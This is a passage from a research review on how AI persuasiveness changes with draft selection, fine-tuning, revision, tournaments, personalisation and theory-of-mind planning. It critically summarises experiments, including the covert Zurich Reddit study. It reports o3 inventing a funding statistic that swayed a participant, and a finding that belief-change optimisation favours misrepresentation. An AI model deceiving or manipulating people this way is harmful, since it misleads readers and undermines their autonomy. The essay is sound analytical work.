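For the two open Llama models together, selection added 2.32 points (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 2.75). Selection made the small Llama model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For the commercial models, the average gain was 0.63 points (0.21 to 1.05). Nearly all of that gain came from the third experiment. The rise from 12 to 20 replies can't explain this, since it increases e(k) by only 15%. The second experiment had far fewer people per commercial model, so chance probably accounts for much of the difference.

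Dividing each gain by e(k) gives a rough estimate of ρ × σ, if we treat a whole conversation as one choice. The estimate is about 1.4 points for the Llama models and 0.4 for the commercial models in the third experiment. The conversations lasted seven turns on average, so the figure for a single reply is probably smaller.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models gain less from selection because their replies vary less, and a comparison within the table supports this. Selection added 2.1 points to Llama-3.1-405B and almost nothing to GPT-4o, although Llama's initial training used about as much computation as outside estimates give for GPT-4o. Size therefore can't fully explain the difference. The two models also differ greatly in their later training, since the researchers trained the Llama models only lightly on conversation, using 100,000 sample dialogues, while OpenAI trains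 its models much more extensively.

The researchers also measured how much the scorer's predictions varied between drafts for each model. Low variation can mean that the drafts were similarly persuasive or that the scorer couldn't tell which were better. This is because the standard deviation of well-calibrated predictions equals ρ × σ, where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual persuasiveness and σ is the standard deviation of actual persuasiveness across drafts. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to send several of a model's drafts to different people and measure the effects.

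Choosing from a wider range of drafts might also help. Each conversation used one of eight persuasion strategies, and the scorer compared only replies written with that strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that choosing across strategies would probably gain more. The strategies' average effects ranged over 3.8 points, from listening first to giving information, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. If drafts within a strategy had a standard deviation of 2 points, mixing strategies would raise it to √(2² + 1.2²), or 2.3, and the gain from choosing the best draft would grow by about a sixth.

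A persuader could get much of that improvement without a scorer, though. Always telling the model to give information beat a random strategy by about 2 points, nearly as much as selection added to the Llama models.

### Training the writer instead

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the Llama models directly on their records of past conversations, a method known as supervised fine-tuning. They chose the quarter of conversations in which people's opinions had moved furthest, after adjusting for the issue, the starting opinion and the person's characteristics, and trained the models to imitate 9,270 of them.

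Fine-tuning alone added only 0.26 points, with an interval from -0.17 to 0.69. It also added little when combined with selection. The small Llama model reached 9.07 points with both methods and 8.97 with selection alone.

One likely reason is that how much someone's opinion changes depends heavily on the person. Many of the most successful conversations were with people who were easy to persuade, so a model that imitates those conversations also copies unremarkable messages. The scorer learned from failures as well as successes, so it could identify which features were associated with success across thousands of people.

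The scorer had learned from people's reactions, so its success doesn't show that a model can become more persuasive just by thinking harder. A better test would have a model write 12 drafts and choose one itself, but the experiment didn't include this. Selection also made the Llama models slightly less accurate (discussed in a later section).

### Can models predict what will persuade?

To choose among its own drafts, a model needs some ability to predict persuasion without having seen the outcomes of earlier attempts. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability on 807 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other, on a similar subject, had not. When shown both replies together, the models tended to choose the second regardless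 of its content, so the researchers had five models score each reply separately from 1 to 10.

Accuracy on such pairs can be converted into the ρ of the selection formula. If scores and true effects are jointly normal, then

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π.

The last column below uses this to estimate the gain from choosing among 12 drafts, again with an invented σ of 2 points.

| Basis for the choice | Accuracy | Implied ρ | Gain in points |
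|---|---|---|---|
| The reply alone | 54-57% | 0.12-0.21 | 0.4-0.7 |
| The reply and the original post | 59-62% | 0.28-0.37 | 0.9-1.2 |
| Average score on six persuasion strategies | 61-63% | 0.33-0.39 | 1.1-1.3 |
| The same six scores, combined by a trained classifier | 61-65% | 0.35-0.44 | 1.1-1.4 |

These estimates could be too high or too low. Errors in the forum's labels make a scorer look worse than it is. But the replies came from different people, so they probably differ more from each other than one model's drafts do, and similar drafts would be harder to rank. The estimates suggest that a scorer that is right only three times in five can still be useful if the drafts vary enough.

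The best result, 64.5%, came from the reasoning model o3 with a classifier trained on 2,746 pairs with known winners. Averaging o3's six scores without the classifier gave 60.6%, the lowest of any model with that method. The classifier improved the other models too, but most of those gains were small enough to be due to chance. *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025) similarly uses a language model's ratings of qualities such as interest and shareability to train a statistical model on forum outcomes.

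Labruna and colleagues also report that the typical error in predicting donations to charity after a persuasive conversation fell from more than 100 with a simple prompt to 4.6 with the trained method. This drop is weak evidence that the method can pick the better message, because a method that had learned only the usual size of a donation would also have avoided the huge errors.

More thinking did not consistently make the scorer more accurate. Given the reply and the original post, o3 was right 59.0% of the time, slightly less often than the four other models. Asking for an explanation along with the score raised o3's accuracy to 60.4% but lowered the small Llama model's from 59.5% to 54.5%.

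Results are very different in mathematics. In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), with the same amount of computation, judges that reasoned at length and chose among 8 answers beat judges that scored 64 answers directly by 4.3% to 6.6%. A judge can find the mistake in a proof by checking it line by line, but it can't assess a message's persuasiveness that way.

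Models are also bad at predicting the size of an effect. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compared predictions by GPT, Gemini and Claude models with the results of experiments that measured beliefs, policy support and actions. On a 0-100 scale, the models' estimates were off by about 9 points on average, while simple statistical models fitted to the participants' demographic data were off by about 4.3. A scorer only has to rank drafts, so it could overestimate every effect by 9 points and still choose well. But if its errors differ from draft to draft, they could easily hide true differences of a point or two.

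### Simulated persuadees as scorers

A model can also test its drafts on a simulated persuadee and keep the one that most changes the persuadee's belief. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trained a persuader on a related signal, the change in a simulated persuadee's belief after each message. The share of the persuader's messages with a negative score fell from 36% before training to 15.5% afterwards. If human conversations are similar, much of the benefit of selection could come from discarding messages that backfire.

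But the scores depended on which model played the persuadee. Among persuadees that were ambivalent and avoided the subject, the trained persuader persuaded 12.5% when Qwen3-14B played them, 62.5% when GPT-5.6 Luna did, and 50% when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. These percentages are imprecise because the test had only 60 scenarios in all, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a draft chosen to persuade one model may not persuade another, let alone a person.

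Choosing the draft that changes beliefs most can also favour dishonest messages. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) measured how 42 persuasion strategies related to belief change in a simulated persuadee, after adjusting for the difficulty of the case and the model doing the persuading. Misrepresentation and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with greater belief change. If the same holds for the drafts a model writes, a scorer that rewards only belief change will tend to pick misleading ones. People may respond differently from a simulated persuadee. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive.

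### Revising a draft

In self-revision, a model writes a draft, lists the draft's weaknesses, rewrites it and perhaps repeats the process. The critic takes over the scorer's job of judging whether each new version is better than the last.

Suppose each proposed revision would raise or lower the persuasive effect by d points, with equal probability, and the critic is right about it with probability p. If the model keeps only the revisions the critic approves, then

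average gain per proposed revision = (p - 0.5) × d.

If d is 1 point and p is 0.57, ten rounds of revision would add 0.7 points. The gain may be smaller in practice, because a model that critiques its own writing can make the same mistake every time. For example, a model that wrongly treats statistics as boring will remove more of them in each round.

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) combined revision with selection, but measured writing quality rather than persuasion. The researchers first tested whether models could recognise good writing, using pairs of texts in which people, mostly experts, had already chosen the better one. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 41%, and the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, o1 and o3 scored 46%, 52% and 64%. Several models tended to prefer AI writing to human writing. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on experts'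 edits scored 74%.

They then had language models write 100 first drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, and produce 20 edited versions of each. Nine professional writers ranked the first draft, a random edited version and the version that the trained scorer liked best, without needing to consider whether any of them would change a reader's mind. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were:

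| Version | Average rank |
|---|---|
| First draft | 2.26 |
| Random edit | 2.09 |
| Edit chosen by the scorer | 1.58 |

Picking an edit at random improved the average rank by 0.17, and choosing among the edits with the scorer improved it by another 0.51. The first gain also partly reflects the scorer, which had already removed edits it rated below the first draft. The scorer was more reliable when the difference between two scores was large. An individual writer agreed with it about 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point on its ten-point scale, and about 80% when they were more than three points apart. A persuasion system could therefore keep the original message unless a revision scores much higher.

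### Debates and tournaments

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), published before the large human trials of AI persuasion, Khan and colleagues had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about a text that the judge couldn't read. To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers had them write several arguments and submit the one that a model rated highest, or critique and refine an argument before submitting it. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Optimising the debaters for persuasiveness helped judges identify the correct answer.

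That result is encouraging for debate but is limited evidence about ordinary persuasion. Each question had a correct answer, and an opponent was ready to attack any misleading argument, safeguards that a person reading a single campaign message doesn't have.

The secret Zurich experiment on ChangeMyView used a more elaborate system with several models. According to Britopian, these models wrote sixteen drafts of each reply, and another language model compared the drafts two at a time in a knockout tournament to choose which one to post. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the experiment's accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months.

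A draft has to win four rounds to come first out of sixteen. If the judge picks the better draft 57% of the time in every round, the best draft has about an 11% chance (0.57⁴) of winning the tournament, compared with 6% for a random pick. A judge that is right 65% of the time would raise this to 18%. The true figures could be higher, since the judge should be right more often when an excellent draft faces a poor one, but a tournament can't correct for a judge that is bad at predicting what persuades people.

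The accounts' success on the forum can't be credited to the tournament, because every reply went through it. The researchers compared generic replies, personalised replies and replies in the community's style, but had no comparison group without the tournament. The overall success rate is also uncertain. According to the University of Melbourne's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, the study didn't control for bots, trolls or deleted posts, and some of the posters it persuaded may have been language models. The forum's moderators called the experiment unauthorised in a statement that appears in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), and the researchers abandoned the study after the backlash.

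## Tailoring a message to known facts about the reader

Personalisation tailors a message to facts about the individual reader, whereas a model can write several drafts and pick the strongest without knowing who will read it. Political campaigners call personalisation microtargeting, and used it long before language models existed. Language models make it cheaper because they can write a separate message for every voter almost for free.

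Personalisation combines three things:

1. *Data.* The persuader obtains facts about the reader. She is 41, say, and has two young children.
2. *Inference.* The model works out what would move her. A parent may care more about road safety than about air quality.
3. *Writing.* The model builds the message around that concern, in a tone that suits her.

Tailoring a message takes facts about the reader, an inference about what will persuade them, and writing that applies it. Only the inference and the writing are deliberation. A campaign that buys a list of voters has more facts, but it has done no extra work on its message and may use the list badly. Most experiments paste a profile into the prompt, which adds all three at once. If the tailored message does no better than a generic one, the facts may have been uninformative, the inference wrong or the writing clumsy.

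### When tailoring can pay

Tailoring helps only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose half of a city's voters are parents and half are shopkeepers, and a campaign has two messages in favour of a car ban. The persuasive effects, in points, are invented:

| Message | Parents | Shopkeepers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer streets, sent to everyone | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| More trade, sent to everyone | 6 | 10 | 8 |
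| The better message for each group | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| The worse message for each group | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Perfect tailoring gains 3 points over sending everyone the same message. If shopkeepers also responded best to the message about safer streets, the campaign should send that message to everyone, and its data about readers would not improve the result.

Mistakes reduce the gain from tailoring. If the model picks the better message for a fraction *a* of readers, the average effect is 5 + 6*a* points. A model that is right 60% of the time reaches 8.6 points, only 0.6 more than without tailoring. If a third message, about cleaner air, moves both groups by 9 points, the model must be right two thirds of the time to match it. A strong general message therefore leaves less for tailoring to add, and poor guesses about the reader can make tailoring worse than sending everyone that message.

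Researchers disagree about how much people differ in practice in their responses to political messages. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites a body of research in which such messages swayed people of different backgrounds in broadly similar ways. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) found larger differences, using video advertisements and no language model. They first showed more than 23,000 people advertisements about either a US citizenship bill or universal basic income, and trained a statistical model on the reactions. They then showed more than 5,000 new people either the best advertisement overall, a random one, or the one the model predicted would work best for that person.

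MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* reports that targeting on a single attribute, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than the best single advertisement, but that adding more attributes didn't help. The benefit of targeting varied considerably between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign. The statistical model used for targeting had data on how thousands of people reacted to each advertisement, which gave it a large advantage over a language model with a profile.

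### Tailored messages

Hackenburg and Margetts tested whether GPT-4 could do the matching without such data. They recruited 8,587 Americans in 2023 and collected ten facts about each, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote a 200-word argument while the participant waited. Some participants got a message based on between one and nine of their own attributes, some got one based on incorrect attributes, and some got one that GPT-4 wrote without any profile. A control group read nothing. The persuasive effects, in percentage points, were:

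| Issue | Correct profile | Incorrect profile | No profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On average, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.23). On China and NATO the generic message was clearly better. Comparing correct with incorrect profiles isolates the value of accurate facts, because GPT-4 had the same task and the same amount of information in both cases. Accurate facts added 1.7 points, which could also be chance (p = 0.15). Each extra attribute added 0.13 points, which was also indistinguishable from zero.

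The averages come in the same order as in the car-ban example when a strong general message is available and the model often guesses wrong. Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best argument for a policy may have little to do with the reader's traits. GPT-4 may have been wrong about what a given group believes. Or it may have known the group's average view and written to a stereotype, which would put off anyone who didn't fit. If the first explanation is right, deliberating about the reader's traits would not help. The other two are errors that a more careful model might avoid, and GPT-4 wrote these messages without a separate reasoning stage.

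In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with two critics that their result does not rule out effective personalisation by AI, since they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. They had GPT-4 argue about immigration with one sample of 1,862 Americans and about teachers' political views in the classroom with another of 1,819. The various kinds of message moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points. The samples were large enough to detect differences of 2 points or more, so the experiments could have missed a smaller gain from tailoring.

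Argyle and colleagues also compared the texts and found that the tailored and generic messages made largely the same core arguments but presented them differently. This helped the experiment by keeping the quality of argument constant, but it also means that GPT-4's tailoring hardly affected the choice of argument. In the car-ban example, all the gain comes from that choice.

The best-known positive results are in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024). In seven small studies with 1,788 people in total, GPT-3 and ChatGPT wrote advertisements and political appeals for particular psychological profiles. One prompt asked for an iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic", and another for someone "reserved and quiet". People tended to prefer messages that matched their profile in 30 of 33 tests, and the preference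 was statistically significant in 20. Telling people that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities made no detectable difference.

Most of these tests compared matching messages with mismatched ones. In the car-ban example, that difference is 6 points, but tailoring gains only 3 points over either of the first two messages and 2 points over the one about cleaner air. The comparison makes tailoring look more useful than it is, because a campaign wouldn't deliberately send people the wrong message.

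Only the last study compared tailored advertisements with generic ones. ChatGPT wrote advertisements for each of 297 people, based on the personality trait on which that person differed most from the average. People who first saw a tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who first saw a generic one, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. The differences for Nike trainers were small enough to be due to chance.

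Matz and colleagues had first tried giving ChatGPT a person's whole personality profile. It tended to write a separate sentence for each trait instead of one message suited to a person with all of them. The problem was in the writing, not the data, so a current model might well do better, especially if it revised its draft.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested short appeals for cancer charities, written by GPT-4.5 and by humans and tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity. Participants each read six appeals and could divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. In the first experiment, with 658 people, appeals written for the wrong kind of reader did worse, but correct tailoring brought no clear gain. In the second, with 642 people, correct tailoring did bring a gain.

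That gain seems to be an average over human and AI appeals. The human writers in the second experiment also tailored their appeals to their own demographic group, so some of the gain may come from their first-hand knowledge of the audience. The gain is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4.5 no longer has GPT-4's problems.

### Tailored conversations

A profile could be more useful in a conversation, where the persuader can draw on it several times. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate for ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another person. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

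With a profile of the participant, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds of bringing the participant closer to its side than a human opponent without one (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Without a profile, its odds were 22% higher than the human's, a difference that could be due to chance. The profile therefore raised GPT-4's odds by about 48% (1.81 / 1.22). Human debaters did no better with a profile.

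This is the strongest published evidence that personalisation makes a language model more persuasive, but it is fragile. The direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without a profile had a p-value of 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and only about 150 people debated each version. Small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because only a large estimate can reach significance. It is also largely unclear how the profile helped. Salvi and colleagues measured tone, analytical language and readability, and found almost no difference between the arguments GPT-4 made with the profile and those it made without.

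The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation on a far larger scale, with three methods:

- *Prompting.* In the first experiment, the model received the person's opinion score and their written explanation of it.
- *Fine-tuning.* In the second, the researchers trained models on past conversations, about half of which came with a fuller profile. This added nine facts, such as age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.
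- *Selection.* In the second and third, the scorer that chose between draft replies received the fuller profile in a random half of conversations.

Across all methods and experiments, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The effect is probably real, but it is about a fifth of the 2.3 points the same models gained when instructed to use facts and evidence.

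Another result from these experiments counts against tailoring. In one of the eight persuasion strategies, moral reframing, the model was told to connect the policy to the audience's core values. This requires the same kind of inference about the reader, yet it persuaded people less than a plain instruction to be persuasive.

The figure of 0.43 measures what a profile adds in a conversation, where even a model without one can use information from the person's replies. A profile might help more in a single message, where there are no replies to use, but neither Hackenburg and Margetts nor Argyle and colleagues found a clear gain there.

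### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers from the University of Zurich tried to persuade people on ChangeMyView who, unlike all these participants, did not know that they were in a study. The researchers' extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes three versions of the system, which they assigned to posts at random. The generic version received only the post. The personalised version also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another language model had inferred from their last 100 posts and comments. In the third version, a model trained on successful comments wrote in the community's style.

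A reply succeeded if it earned a delta, the forum's mark for a changed view.

| Version | Share of replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community style | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Personalisation added 1.2 percentage points. If the three versions had about 160 posts each, the 95% confidence interval runs from about -7 to +10 points, so the experiment can't show whether the profile helped, hurt or made no difference. The inferred profiles may also have been wrong, and the abstract doesn't mention any check of their accuracy.

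The gap between the models and human users is much larger, but it doesn't come from a randomised comparison. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts and dropped those that were later deleted, which left 478. If people were more likely to delete a post after an unsuccessful discussion, the remaining posts would overstate the models' success.

The main ethical objection is that the users had not consented, even though the university's ethics committee had approved the study and a researcher read each comment before it was posted. The researchers planned to tell the community only after the experiment ended, and in the meantime their system profiled users' ethnicity and politics to change their minds.

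These problems also limit the experiment's value as evidence. The researchers wrote the abstract while the experiment was still running and later abandoned the study, so they never published a full paper whose methods others could examine. No one could ethically repeat the experiment to check the abstract's figures. The accounts also used invented identities, so a reader may have responded to a false claim of experience rather than to the argument.

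### Why the results differ

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) calls the findings on tailoring conflicting, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) contrasts studies in which tailoring helped with large studies in which it added little to a strong generic prompt. The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues can't resolve the conflict, because only one of the studies they reviewed explicitly used personalisation.

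Sample size probably explains much of the conflict. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points, an experiment needs roughly

n = 2 × (2.8 × s / d)²

people in each group, where s is the standard deviation of the final answers after adjusting for the first ones. If s is 20 points, detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 1,600 people per group, and detecting 0.43 points takes about 34,000. With 150 people per group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 6.5 points or more. If a profile is really worth about half a point, most small experiments will find nothing, and a few will find an effect that is much too large.

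Matz and colleagues found that participants preferred messages that matched their personality. Of their 33 results, 20 were significant, far more than chance would produce. But when each participant saw only one version of a message, matching raised the ratings without clearly changing how much people said they would pay or donate.

The kind of data may matter too. Age and party only roughly indicate what a person cares about, and *Personalized to Persuade* reports the view that effective tailoring needs psychological traits or moral values. It also notes that ChatGPT and Claude store memories of their users, which could give a persuader much richer information than a survey does. This is a reasonable objection to Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, but it is less convincing against the 2025 experiments, in which the models received people's own explanations of their views and still gained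 less than a point.

### Whether more thinking helps to predict a person's views

In nearly all these experiments, the model received a profile and wrote immediately. More deliberation might help it infer more accurately what the reader is like. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?*, using the comment histories of 500 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. For each new discussion, a model received a user's comments from earlier discussions and had to predict which position the user would take. There were about six positions on average, so random guessing would be right about one time in six.

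The researchers compared a single prediction with six methods that spend more inference-time compute. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for four of the methods, on 781 test cases:

| Method | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 27.5 | 24.5 | 26.9 |
| Four predictions, chosen by agreement | 27.5 | 24.6 | 27.5 |
| Four deliberately varied predictions, chosen by the model's stated probabilities | 25.5 | 21.8 | 20.6 |
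| Planning before predicting | 21.3 | 23.3 | 22.4 |
| Repeated revision of one prediction | 26.4 | 21.5 | 23.8 |

Even the best of the six methods improved accuracy by less than 1 percentage point for each model, and several made it worse. The single prediction already included up to three sentences of reasoning, so these results show only that adding more reasoning in these ways barely helped, not that reasoning is useless.

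The extra computation failed in two ways. When Gemini 3.7 Flash made four ordinary predictions of the user's position, they contained only 1.3 different positions on average, and the real one was missing in about two thirds of cases. When it made deliberately varied predictions, they included the real position 73% of the time, but the model then picked it in only 35% of those cases, compared with 25% for a random choice among four.

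A method that scored each position against the user's own past comments did slightly better, with 28.0% correct for Qwen3-8B. When the researchers replaced these with another user's comments, accuracy fell to 25.7%. The difference was not statistically conclusive, but it suggests that evidence about the right person matters more than more computation on the same evidence.

In the car-ban example, the average effect is 5 + 6a, so raising the model's accuracy by 1 percentage point adds 0.06 points of persuasion. The comparison is loose because predicting what someone believes differs from predicting what would change their mind. A persuader often knows the reader's position, as the models did in the first of the 2025 experiments, and has to work out which argument would shift it. That is probably harder, since people's old comments show what they thought far more often than what persuaded them.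 If the profile doesn't contain the answer, thinking longer is unlikely to help, and the persuader would do better by asking the reader.

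## Working out what the other person thinks

Asking the reader questions helps only a persuader who knows what to ask and how to use the answers. Psychologists treat this skill as part of theory of mind, the ability to understand people's behaviour in terms of what they believe and want. In the classic test, a child watches Sally put a marble in a basket, and then someone moves it to a box without Sally seeing. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will predict that she'll look in the basket.

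Language models often pass written versions of this test. But passing only requires predicting where someone will look, and the rule that people look for things where they last saw them is enough for that. Planning theory of mind is harder because it requires understanding how beliefs and desires cause behaviour, and using this to work out how to change someone's mind.

Suppose a persuader wants a shopkeeper to support the car ban. Predicting her reaction is easy, since she will probably worry about lost trade. Changing her mind takes more work:

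1. *Asking.* The persuader asks how her customers reach the shop.
2. *Inferring.* She replies that nearly all of them drive. The persuader concludes that her opposition depends on this belief, and not on a love of cars.
3. *Planning a disclosure.* A survey showing that most shoppers walk would probably win her over, while a remark about new limits on deliveries would put her off. The persuader mentions only the survey.

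A model can be good at predicting what someone thinks without being able to persuade them. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, guided the small model Qwen3-8B through inferring a persuadee's desires, then their beliefs, and then the best strategy. With this guidance, it beat GPT-5 by 22.8% at predicting beliefs and by 17.0% at predicting strategies. But the test used existing dialogues with human-checked labels, so the result doesn't show that the model would persuade anyone better.

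### A round of MindGames

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests the whole process with a game called MindGames. A persuader tries to get a persuadee to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or does not affect each of three outcomes, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, including four that the persuadee doesn't know.

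The round below is based on an example about AI policy, with invented values for the five facts the persuadee already knows. The persuadee likes fast development, safety and public trust equally, so each increase counts as +1 and each decrease as -1. Facts the persuadee doesn't know count as 0 until the persuader reveals them.

| Proposal | Speed | Safety | Trust | Score at the start | Score after two facts | Score after all four |
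|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 (missing) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | +1 (missing) | 0 | +1 (missing) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | -1 (missing) | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The persuader wants A, but the persuadee initially prefers C. If the persuader reveals that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, the persuadee chooses A. If the persuader also reveals the two missing facts about B, the persuadee chooses B instead. Promoting only A isn't enough, because A and C then tie at 1, and the persuadee keeps its earlier choice in a tie. The researchers used software to generate rounds with this structure, so that neither revealing everything nor promoting one proposal would win.

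In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the persuadee knows and values. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to find out by asking. A persuader who reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 - 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding the two damaging facts, and the bracketed term is the chance of then including both useful ones. The probability is highest, at 7.5%, with six facts.

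### Three kinds of persuadee

The group's follow-up study, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested the reasoning model o3 as a persuader in three experiments. In the first, it had to persuade a bot that answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and that followed its assigned values exactly, so rhetoric had no effect. In the second, people played the bot's role and earned a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fitted their assigned values. In the third, people used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. Human persuaders played the same games for comparison.

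| Persuadee | o3, hidden | Humans, hidden | o3, revealed | Humans, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People in assigned roles | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When o3 could see what the bot knew and valued, it did far better than people, but when it had to find this out, it did no better than chance. It could evidently work out which facts would change the bot's choice, but it rarely gathered the information it needed to do so. The human figures come from 124 people in the 2025 study, whose results ranged from winning no games to winning every game.

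When o3 tried to persuade people, its weakness in the hidden condition disappeared. Its lead over human persuaders in that condition was not statistically significant in either experiment (p = 0.10 and p = 0.58), but its lead in the revealed condition was significant in both.

The researchers also counted how often each persuader asked about the persuadee's knowledge or values and how many facts it revealed. These are the averages per game in the hidden condition:

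| Persuadee | Questions, o3 | Questions, humans | Facts revealed, o3 | Facts revealed, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 4.7 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| People in assigned roles | 0.4 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| People with their own values | 0.6 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 2.6 |

In every experiment, o3 asked fewer questions and revealed about twice as much information as human persuaders. It was only slightly more selective in the revealed condition, where it was shown what the persuadee thought. There it gave 4.0, 3.7 and 4.9 facts per game across the experiments, though two well-chosen facts would have been enough to persuade the bot.

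### Persuasion without planning

The researchers conclude that a model can persuade people without planning theory of mind. Their best evidence comes from calculating what the rational bot would have chosen in the human games, given the same facts. In the second experiment's hidden condition, o3 persuaded 51% of people, but its disclosures would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of games. The figures for human persuaders were 34% and 2%. Most of the persuasion by both people and models must therefore have come from something other than a well-planned choice of facts.

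Part of the explanation is that people are easier partners than the bot, since they often said what they wanted without being asked and could give way to the persuader in a tie. Poor decisions don't seem to be the reason, because in the second experiment people made the same choice as the bot would have in 61% of games, an equally good one in 20%, and a better one in 19%.

Rhetoric probably contributed too. In one conversation in the third experiment, about ocean energy, o3 told a participant that 2% of project revenue would restore kelp beds and coral. The game showed persuaders only whether each proposal would raise, lower or not affect each outcome, so o3 apparently made this up. The participant chose o3's proposal. A person could reasonably find such a detail convincing, though the bot would have ignored it.

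The researchers' own analysis gives little support to their suggestion that o3 succeeded by flooding people with information. When they adjusted for who the persuader was, persuaders were not reliably more successful in games with more disclosures, and in the second experiment longer messages were associated with less success.

Whether o3 lacks planning theory of mind is a separate question, and it depends mainly on the games against the bot. The researchers interpret o3's failure there as a sign that it relies on associations between situations and persuasive tactics, without a model of how beliefs cause choices. They concede several other explanations:

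- o3 may be poor at planning over many steps, or at remembering who knows what, in ways that have nothing to do with minds.
- It may have learned from ordinary conversation to expect partners who volunteer information, and the bot never did.
- GPT-4o decided which messages contained a question or a disclosure, and it made mistakes. In a check of 74 messages, it missed 8 of the 34 in which a human rater saw a disclosure. A missed disclosure could cost the persuader the game, though this affected people as well as o3.

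The 2025 study helps narrow these down. Moore and colleagues gave models several versions of the hidden condition, with 20 games in each. The reasoning model o1-preview, a predecessor of o3, won about 20% of games in the normal version, and a hint that it might ask questions did not help. It won 60% when the prompt included an example of a successful game. It won 80%, about as often as in the revealed condition, when it had to choose explicitly between asking and disclosing at each turn. So o1-preview could ask the right questions and use the answers, but seldom did so on its own.

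This can still count as a failure of planning theory of mind, since realising that you need to ask is part of the skill. But anyone who builds a persuasion system can prompt the model to ask.

The same study contains some evidence that private reasoning helps. In the revealed condition, o1-preview won 78% of games and DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, won about 70%. GPT-4o and two Llama models, which are not reasoning models, won 20% or less. In the altered versions of the hidden condition, these models asked more questions but didn't win more often, so they apparently couldn't use the answers.

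This gap between reasoning models and others is much larger than the one OpenAI found in its persuasion tests. But the models also differ in ways other than reasoning, and the task suits reasoning unusually well. Each round has a correct solution that the persuader can calculate. The persuadee in the task decides only by adding up pluses and minuses, which few real people do.

### Small samples and excluded games

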